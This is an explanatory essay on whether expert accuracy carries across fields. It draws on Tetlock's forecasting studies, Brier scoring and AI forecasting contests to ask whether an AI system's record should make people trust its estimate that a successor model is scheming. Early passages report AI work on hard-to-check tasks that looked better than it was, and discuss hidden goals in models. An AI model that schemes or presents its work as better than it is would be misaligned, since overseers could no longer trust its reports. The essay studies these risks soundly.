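# Does expertise carry across fields? Human experts and the case for trusting AI systems

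## Why accuracy in one field may not count in another

Expertise is knowledge gained from training or experience in a field that leads to consistently better results there than other people get. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of the psychology of expert judgment, define it similarly and stress that it is specific to its field, so the ability to escape checkmate has nothing to do with the ability to detect fraud. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far such skill carries from one field to another. The question matters because people use an adviser's past successes to decide whether to believe the adviser about something new, and they now do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

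Suppose a company's AI system has answered thousands of checkable questions correctly, writing proofs that passed a proof-checking program and code that passed its tests. The company then asks the system how likely it is that the next, more capable model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. The system answers 2%. Nobody can check this estimate. The direct test would be to put the new model where it could do serious harm and wait, but the estimate should help prevent that harm.

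In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a proposal to have AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) do a growing share of AI safety research. The agents would eventually help to estimate whether their own successors are safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Some of the research can be checked definitively, such as whether a proof holds. But the research also includes tasks with no clear criteria for success, such as judging how well an honesty test predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere, or how much independent evidence ten studies provide if they share an assumption. On many of these tasks human judgment errs systematically, so reviewers miss mistakes.

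Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes research that experiments can correct from conceptual work that evaluators can assess only by "just thinking about it". In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that work with AI systems on hard-to-check tasks often seemed to go well but later proved much less useful. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the errors it describes all made the work look better than it was.

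### The argument from human experts

Should thousands of right answers make anyone trust the 2%? A case for saying no starts from what psychologists have found out about people:

1. Human accuracy seldom carries across fields.
2. It forms only where feedback is good.
3. Experts misjudge where their skill ends.
4. AI systems resemble human experts in the relevant respects.
5. So nobody should carry an AI system's record from one field over to another.

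Larrick and Feiler cite an experiment on chess to support the claim that accuracy seldom carries over between fields. After glancing at a board, masters recalled positions from real games better than novices did, but they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The claim about feedback is less disputed. Weather forecasters, for example, learn within a day whether it rained, while a clinical psychologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

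The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions* that expertise is patchy, so experts cannot tell precisely where their own ends. A 2009 paper by Kahneman and Gary Klein, excerpted in The Acquirer's Multiple's *Daniel Kahneman* (2020), gives the example of financial analysts, who may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced, even though the two tasks look alike to both analysts and outsiders.

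The argument depends mostly on the resemblance between AI systems and human experts. A reader could accept everything it says about humans and still reject the conclusion by arguing that an AI system learns in a different way and from far more material. The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a record in mathematics does not justify trusting a safety estimate until somebody finds evidence that the skill transfers. The strong reading is that the estimate is probably bad. The premises support the weak reading much better, since a lack of evidence that the skill transfers does not show that it fails to transfer.

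A person who has to decide about the 2% can test the premises in steps. They first score the record, because without a score there is no known accuracy to carry over. They then ask whether the field could have taught the skill, which tests the premise about feedback. To test whether accuracy seldom crosses fields, they find out how far a human expert's skill extends. Doing the same for AI systems is the main test of whether they resemble human experts, although every step turns up likenesses and differences. Next, they check whether confidence drops outside the field, which tests the premise about misjudged boundaries. Last, they decide how much trust to carry into the new field.

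### Scoring a record

A track record is a set of past judgments scored against what turned out to be true. Reputation is not a substitute, and neither are a few striking successes, since in a small sample a bold guess that happens to be right looks like skill. Larrick and Feiler cite a finding that economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse with their later predictions.

The usual score for forecasts in the form of probabilities is the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, work through a simple case. A forecaster gives 75% to an event, which leaves 25% for its not happening, and the event happens. The score is

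(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. Lower scores are better: a forecast scores 0 if it gave 100% probability to the outcome that occurred, and 2 if it gave 100% probability to an outcome that did not.

An expert's score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. One baseline is to give every outcome equal odds, which scores 0.5 on any question with two options. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who forecast world events over two years in a tournament for US intelligence research. Equal odds would have scored 0.53 on their questions, because some had more than two options. The forecasters did better, averaging 0.30. They clearly knew something, but equal odds is a weak baseline. A rule such as always predicting "no change" is harder to beat in any field where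 things mostly stay as they are.

Some researchers square only the gap between forecast and outcome for the event itself, which halves every score on a two-option question and puts the scale between 0 and 1. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, uses this version, on which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The paper gives 0.086 for a group of elite forecasters. On the 0-to-2 scale that score doubles to 0.172, which makes the gap with the tournament's 0.30 much smaller. The questions also differed, and because questions vary in difficulty, any comparison of scores across fields is risky.

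### Calibration and discrimination

A single score mixes two different abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency: of the things a calibrated judge calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way to separate them:

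Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty here is the score a judge would get by always forecasting the base rate, the overall share of events that happen.

Suppose a cautious judge forecasts ten events, of which five happen. The judge gives five of them a 60% chance, and three of those happen. The judge gives the other five a 40% chance, and two happen. The judge is perfectly calibrated but has hardly distinguished the events that happen from those that don't. With a base rate of 50%, uncertainty is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Miscalibration is 0. Each group's frequency differs from the base rate by 0.1, so discrimination is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the final score is 0.50 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.48. Averaging the individual scores also gives 0.48, since six forecasts leaned the right way and score 0.32 each, while four leaned the wrong way and score 0.72 each.

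Other judges could face the same ten events:

| Judge | Forecasts, with what happened | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 50% on all ten (5 happen) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 60% on five (3 happen), 40% on five (2 happen) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Sharp | 80% on five (4 happen), 20% on five (1 happens) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Badly scaled | 90% on five (5 happen), 60% on five (none happen) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

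The badly scaled judge separates the events perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities. Anyone who had seen enough of this judge's scored forecasts could correct them by reading 60% as "no". Nobody can correct the cautious judge's forecasts this way, because they lack the information needed to separate the events. Nobody can correct the system that says 2% either, because nobody has scored its answers to questions of that kind.

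### Transfer, and three claims about it

Transfer means using a skill learned on one task to do better on another. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) distinguishes near transfer, to a very similar task, from far transfer, such as from school subjects to life outside school. Transfer can also be negative, when experience with one task makes people worse at another. *Learning and Transfer* describes a student who practised memorising strings of digits for over a year and went from remembering about seven digits to more than 70. The student had learned to read the digits as running times, such as 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile, but could still remember only about seven letters. One person using a technique specific to numbers is limited evidence, but the case shows that a large improvement on one task can fail to carry over even to a similar one.

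Some evidence suggests that skill does carry over. According to *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, transfer is substantial under some conditions, but the conditions that matter for many key questions remain untested. Larrick and Feiler describe short lessons in weighing costs and benefits that improved people's decisions in a different context or a month later. In the forecasting tournament, people who were accurate about one region of the world tended to be accurate about others, and Mellers and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that accuracy seldom carries over, but its strength depends on whether China and the eurozone are two fields or two topics within the field of forecasting world events.

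Writers on expertise often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Experts are no better outside their field than laypeople.
- Experts are worse outside their field than inside it.
- Experts are poor even inside their field.

The comparison with laypeople shows how two groups perform on the same questions. To find out whether experts do worse outside their field, a researcher must test the same people on questions from both inside and outside it, allowing for any difference in difficulty. To find out whether experts are poor in their own field, the researcher must compare them with a baseline there. A physician might forecast elections better than most voters do, but far less accurately than she diagnoses pneumonia. A stock picker who cannot beat chance at picking stocks has no accuracy to lose when he moves to another field.

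Much of the well-known evidence of poor expert judgment comes from experts' own fields. Early studies found practising clinical psychologists no better than psychology students at making diagnoses, and Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found them only marginally better than novices at predicting political events. These results don't show that skill fails to carry over to other fields, because the experts showed little skill in their own. Experts can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Larrick and Feiler report a comparison in which information technology experts estimated facts about their field more accurately than undergraduates did, but were just as badly calibrated. Both groups gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and both groups' ranges contained it less than half the time.

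The argument that an AI system's accuracy in one field may not count in another depends on human experts being meaningfully worse outside their field than inside it. The argument can hold even if they still do better than laypeople there. Evidence that experts perform poorly in their own field has little bearing on an AI system with an excellent record in its own. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a layperson would be for an AI system. It could be a human novice or an older, weaker model, and the choice could change the result.

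### How developers train an AI model

These models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and learns their patterns. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that score well and penalise those that do not.

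The reward can come from two sources, which *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if not. It works only where there is an answer to match or, for computer code, a test to run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences among responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward. This works for almost any request, but it rewards what people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues warn that where people judge badly, training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

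AI systems, like people, get good feedback in some fields and poor feedback in others. But they resemble human specialists only loosely, because pre-training covers nearly every subject that people write about, and gains from reinforcement learning in one field do carry over to others. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model in different ways. Verifiable rewards on mathematics problems raised its score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its win rate on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Human-preference rewards on chat requests brought it to 79.2% in mathematics and 61.2% in conversation. Each kind of training raised both scores, but the model trained only on checkable problems ended far behind in conversation. Another AI model judged the conversations, so the conversation score measures how much that judge liked the responses, not whether they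 were true.

Some people in the industry hope that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also produce skill at uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues trace this suggestion to a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Models already write well, which seems to support it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it directly. People can't judge safety estimates this way, and they would need a way to tell good estimates from bad ones before they could find out whether skill at checkable tasks had carried over.

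## Scoring the record: what political experts' forecasts showed

The best-known scored record of human experts' forecasts comes from politics. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people whose work involved some forecasting of world affairs to put probabilities on future events. He collected and scored their answers for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants included political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Some of the numbers are embarrassing, but the book is more interesting as a test of whether accuracy depends on staying in one's own field than as proof that experts are useless, which is how people often cite it.

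Tetlock usually gave participants three possible outcomes. In examples from *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* on the Jason Collins blog, they might be asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a 70% chance.

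Published totals for these forecasts differ widely. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361, while Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts probabilities and the smaller one counts answered questions, since each question called for three probabilities and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The match is not exact, because the division leaves a remainder and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues' *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives a third figure of about 29,000. The smaller total, about 100 questions per expert, is the better guide to how much evidence the study holds, because three probabilities that must add up to 100% are not three separate pieces of evidence.

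### Experts against the baselines

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rivals. One gave equal odds to every outcome, and he nicknamed it the chimp, after a chimpanzee throwing darts. Others used base rates, or assumed that each case would continue its own recent trend. The most elaborate were statistical models (autoregressive distributed lag models) that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the scores, on a measure where higher is better:

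| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Equal odds (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Human experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates for the whole period, future included | 0.00 |
| Extrapolation of each case's trend, aggressive | 0.025 |
| Extrapolation of each case's trend, cautious | 0.035 |
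| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The experts did only slightly better than a rule that gave every outcome equal odds, and worse than both kinds of extrapolation. They tied with a rule that had an unfair advantage, because it used how often each outcome went on to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

The statistical models did best, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. This comparison may favour the models, because it requires outcomes that fit into a numerical series. In *Book review* (2006), Bayesian Investor could guess how Tetlock had built such a series for inflation but not for the end of apartheid.

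Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

Overconfidence this large can cancel out real knowledge in a forecaster's score. A forecaster who says 90% on a series of two-option questions and is right on 70% of them averages 0.50 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, because each right answer scores 0.02 and each wrong one 1.62. Giving equal odds on every question would also score 0.50, even though this forecaster picks the right option more often than chance. Someone who learned to treat the 90% forecasts as 70% would improve the average to 0.42.

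This also explains why some summaries put the experts below the chimp and others just above it. Louis Menand's New Yorker review, quoted on the blog Isegoria, reports that the experts did worse than equal odds on calibration, the first of Tetlock's two scales. Equal odds are hard to beat on calibration alone if each of the three outcomes happens about a third of the time. The experts made up for this on discrimination, where equal odds score zero.

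The worst forecasters in the book were Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts and worse than if they had given every outcome equal odds. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that this is the book's only major comparison between experts and laypeople. The comparison does not support the claim that experts know no more than the public.

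### Inside and outside the specialty

Tetlock also had experts forecast on regions or topics outside their specialties. A scholar of Soviet politics might forecast Canadian elections, for example. Tetlock called experts in this role "dilettantes", a word that has misled many readers because they were trained professionals. On average, they did about as well as the specialists. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review for investors, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that specialists overestimated the chances of rare events by more than dilettantes did. Summaries that put experts only slightly ahead of novices fit this comparison, not the one with the students.

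So the book does not show accuracy collapsing outside forecasters' specialties. This could be because forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, or because the specialists had no special skill to lose. The average scores fit both explanations, but individual scores help to separate them. According to LeCompte, forecasters who beat their peers on short-range questions also beat them on long-range questions and on questions outside their specialties. Luck would not have produced that pattern, and specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain why they did better outside their specialties.

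This result counts against the view that experts are simply bound to their fields. It agrees with what Mellers and colleagues later found in the intelligence tournament, where accuracy about one region went with accuracy about others. But the result has limited reach, because every question concerned politics or economics and used much the same format. A simple habit such as avoiding extreme probabilities would have raised a person's score on all of them. LeCompte also gives no figure for how strong the link was. Such a habit is still worth having, though, and it did carry across specialties.

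Knowledge of the subject helped up to a point, as the students' scores show. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the predictive returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly", so that distinguished specialists judge a new situation no better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. The results for dilettantes support only part of this, because most newspaper readers lack the dilettantes' professional training.

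### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock then looked for what separated the better forecasters from the worse. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the political left or right made no significant difference, and more famous experts were slightly less accurate. Accuracy was most strongly linked to style of thinking. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book, Tetlock (2005) writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think." He borrowed his names for two styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory and readily call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes, who forecast better, draw on several theories and often change their minds.

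On the measure in the table, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025. Foxes did better than equal odds, hedgehogs did worse, and both did worse than extrapolation. Tetlock also used Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should move a probability, to calculate how much the experts should have changed their views once they knew the outcome. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%, so hedgehogs responded much more to evidence that they were right than to evidence that they were wrong.

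Foxes forecast better inside their specialties than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. The near-tie between specialists and dilettantes may therefore be an average of these opposite effects. Foxes may have used what they knew to improve their forecasts, while hedgehogs used it to build a stronger case for their theory. If so, whether a person's accuracy carries over depends on the person, and knowing more about a subject is sometimes a reason to trust a forecaster less.

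Hedgehogs defended their records by saying that their forecasts had nearly come true, that they had been right to err on the safe side, or that bold forecasts deserve extra credit. Tetlock rescored the results to allow for each defence, and LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that either the book or a 2010 symposium on it had already considered all his arguments.

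The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs held different theories, so their extreme errors partly cancelled out.

The foxes' advantage was not robust either, since the same people with the same knowledge lost it when the form of the task changed. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios and to give each one a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, who found merit in so many of the scenarios. According to the Jason Collins blog, the exercise lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level, even after they adjusted their numbers to add up to 1.

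### Whether the questions were fair

In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, Caplan mainly objects to Tetlock's choice of questions. Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy, since one of his criteria was that a question should not annoy participants by being dumb. Caplan argues that specialists agree on the answers to those easy questions and would have forecast them far better than chance. Tetlock also made random guessing more accurate by dividing the possible answers into sensible ranges, which ruled out absurd forecasts such as an economy growing by a million per cent.

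The share of easy questions in a test can change how far an expert beats equal odds, even when the expert's knowledge stays the same. On a three-option question, equal odds score 0.67 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. Suppose an expert scores 0.65 on hard questions. On easy ones, the expert gives 96% to the right answer and 2% to each of the others, which scores almost 0. If all the questions are hard, the expert leads by 0.02, but if half are easy, the expert averages about 0.33 and leads by 0.34.

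Caplan's objection is weaker against the comparison with extrapolation, because many easy questions are easy because nothing is going to change, and a rule that predicts "no change" gets those right too. Experts would beat that rule on easy questions only where they agreed that something would change. The objection also affects the comparison with dilettantes. If specialists share settled knowledge that other professionals lack, a test without settled questions will understate how much better they are in their own field. Politicians who want a particular answer are similarly selective when they cite the most extreme expert opinions and ignore the large area on which experts agree.

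Another response is that these people were never experts in forecasting. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, describes expertise as knowing unusually many facts about a subject, without having a reliable method for turning them into predictions. On this view, the experts' poor scores are a failure of transfer. Explaining how the Soviet leadership worked and predicting who would lead it in five years are different tasks within the same subject, and a person may have learned only the first. The word "field" is therefore ambiguous, since someone can go beyond their competence while staying on the same topic.

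Tetlock has accepted some of this. He said in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that he doesn't think subject experts are useless, only that on some kinds of question they know less than they think or can't beat a simple rule. He and his co-authors have also acknowledged that the study gave participants little reason to do their best. Participants were promised anonymity, so there were no public winners or losers, and they may have given many of their answers without much thought.

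### The Good Judgment Project

The next large test, the US intelligence tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, did reward accuracy. Five research teams competed in it from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were about events between a month and a year ahead, and according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. They covered subjects as varied as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe.

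The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or markets. Better statistics for combining the forecasts added 35%, more than the other three combined.

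Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them into elite teams. Some of the experts the researchers consulted predicted that this would fail. If the top 2% had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. Instead, the superforecasters improved in both calibration and discrimination. This is good evidence of skill, which a single year's ranking cannot provide. It does not show how much of their later success came from the forecasters themselves, since they now worked with other strong forecasters and knew they had been singled out. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues proposed experiments to find out.

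In a 2015 talk for Edge, Tetlock said that superforecasters could predict events 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 80 days ahead. That makes them much better than their peers, but not necessarily better than specialists.

### The "30% better than analysts" claim

A newspaper column in 2013, drawing on leaked results, started the story that the project's top forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The detailed source that people now cite is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. It does not support the claim, as technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) explain in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of all the studies they could find. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are usernames on the forum where the review appeared.)

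Goldstein and colleagues compared two sets of combined forecasts on 139 questions. The analysts' internal prediction market, in which people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability, had a Brier score of 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% better. It polled forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because several different reasons to lean towards "yes" justify more confidence together than any one does alone.

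When the Good Judgment Project's forecasters traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. So the gap probably reflects, at least in part, a better way of combining forecasts. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best method after trying about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it.

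The review's first version credited the winning score to superforecasters and had to be corrected. A reader objected in the comments that the method had drawn on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and the company Good Judgment later confirmed that the paper had no pool made up of superforecasters alone. Another reader noted that the analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The famous claim therefore rests on a comparison between mostly ordinary forecasters and analysts who may have been working outside their own fields.

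Few studies properly compare generalist forecasters with specialists. In the best one that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. On this evidence, a good generalist can predict current events about as well as specialists can, but most of the evidence that generalists are much better has not held up.

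### Hard or impossible

Tetlock's book is weak evidence for the conclusion Kahneman and Klein drew from his results in 2009, that long-range political forecasting is impossible because the course of history depends on too many accidents. If they were right, no record in the field could justify trust. Most of the book's questions closed within five years, and over those periods the statistical models explained far more of the outcomes than people did, so at least some of the outcomes were predictable in ways the experts missed. Still, Tetlock said in his Edge talk that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance on five-year questions, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

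Later evidence is a little more encouraging. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about things that change slowly, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. One set of questions was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about which countries' borders would change. He could score the last of the forecasts in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

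Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters on the nuclear questions. Their average Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. The advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, which was twice as high among the specialists. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true base rates, which nobody could have known in advance. They had no advantage on questions about borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within chance. Errors on those questions grew 2.5 times as fast as on the nuclear questions as the forecast period lengthened.

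The study had only 47 participants, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of them counted as proliferation specialists. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and time span as separate cases, but a country that tested a weapon within five years counts again at ten years and at 25. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that they favored the forecasters by asking easy questions in a placid period.

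Even so, one demonstration of skill is enough to refute the claim that skill is impossible, and this study is a reasonable candidate. In 2005, specialists' knowledge seemed to add almost nothing. Here it helped on proliferation but not on the neighbouring topic of borders, which better fits the idea that expertise is patchy. The study does not settle whether proliferation specialists would also have beaten non-specialists on borders, because it compared the two groups separately for each topic.

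The same forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war. The proliferation specialists put the risk within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10-year and 25-year questions together. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. One decade without a nuclear war is very little evidence of whether 5% or 13% was the better estimate. As long as a disaster has not happened, forecasters who gave it a lower probability get better Brier scores.

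That makes it hard to use a record to assess the AI system that gave a 2% chance that the next model is scheming. If the system gave a long series of low estimates and no visible disaster followed, its record would look excellent even if the estimates were too low.

### AI systems in forecasting contests

AI systems now compete with people on questions similar to those in the intelligence tournament. These contests are a good test of a model because the events haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in its training data. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

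Metaculus also compares teams directly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports how ten professional forecasters did against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

The best AI systems' scored forecasts are therefore about as good as those of skilled human generalists. Forecasting tests judgment under uncertainty, which proofs and code do not. The likeness to human forecasters is fairly close here, because superforecasters do well on many subjects without specialising in them, and a model that has learned from text on nearly every subject might do well for some of the same reasons.

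Tetlock could identify which questions lay outside a scholar's specialty, but this is hard to do for a model with such broad training. The professional forecasters are also generalists, so a tie with them doesn't show that the bots would match specialists on a question like nuclear proliferation. Finally, it took a team of ten bots to achieve that tie. Tetlock's hedgehogs were far more accurate as a group than individually, and a company that consults a single model may likewise get less accuracy than the team's score suggests.

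An overall score also doesn't show the between-field spread, which is how much one judge's accuracy varies from field to field. Imagine two bots that each average 0.30 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, over equal numbers of questions about elections, economics and technology. One scores 0.30 on all three subjects. The other scores 0.10 on elections, 0.20 on economics and 0.60 on technology, which is worse than the 0.50 it would have scored by giving equal odds on two-option questions. Only the first bot's record gives any reason to trust it on technology. The Metaculus totals don't show which of the two the leading bots resemble. Finding out would require separate scores for each subject, with enough questions in each to rule out luck.

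### What to ask of a record

Anyone shown a track record, whether a pundit's or an AI system's, should first check which questions it covers. Even if the company's system had added forecasting contests to its record on proofs and code, the record would still include no questions about hidden goals in a more capable model. Tetlock's findings on experts also show that skill at explaining a topic doesn't guarantee skill at making predictions about it.

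The 2% estimate also needs a baseline for comparison. A natural one would be the share of earlier models that turned out to be scheming. If there are no reliable figures for that share, nobody can tell whether the system's judgment adds anything to it.

The number of scored answers matters most when the probabilities are low. Suppose the system had given a 2% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and none of them happened. That would not confirm the system's estimates, because even if the true chance had been 10% each time, five times the estimate, there would still have been a 12% chance that none would happen (0.9^20).

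Results also depend on who chose the questions, and when. Tetlock left out easy questions, which made experts look worse against chance. A company selling a system has an incentive to make it look better. It could report only the subjects on which the system does well, or try twenty scoring methods and report the one that gives the best score. A buyer can guard against this by writing the questions and fixing the baseline and scoring rule before asking the system for answers.

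## Checking whether the field could have taught the skill

A good score can come from luck, and some judgments are never scored. In both cases it helps to ask whether the person or system had any way of learning to judge well. Psychologists have mostly approached this by asking when to trust an experienced professional's intuition. Kahneman and Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of that question. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they mostly agreed.

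### Fire commanders and clinicians

Klein worked in a tradition called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people on the job. In the 1980s he and two colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only if they couldn't easily fix the first.

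Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and listed the signs they had used. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which were then used to build a training programme. This is better evidence than reputation, because blood tests later showed whether the nurses were right, although Kahneman and Klein don't say how often the nurses raised false alarms.

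Kahneman came from the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which looks for systematic errors in judgment. A 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl was an early influence on that tradition. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians ignored base rates when they discussed individual cases. Kahneman read the book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

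The two traditions also measured expertise differently. Klein's colleagues usually identified experts by peer judgment and treated the best practitioners as the standard. Kahneman's colleagues compared professionals with a formula that made the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can easily do better than a novice and worse than the formula, so the two traditions disagreed partly because they used different baselines.

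### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

To reconcile their findings, Kahneman and Klein started from an account of intuition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. In Simon's account, a feature of the situation, called the cue, reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier cases, and that knowledge supplies the answer. He wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse can recognise a sick baby without being able to list the signs, much as a child recognises a dog.

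If intuition is recognition, experts can develop it only in a field where some signs reliably go with what is true or what happens next. They also need an adequate opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

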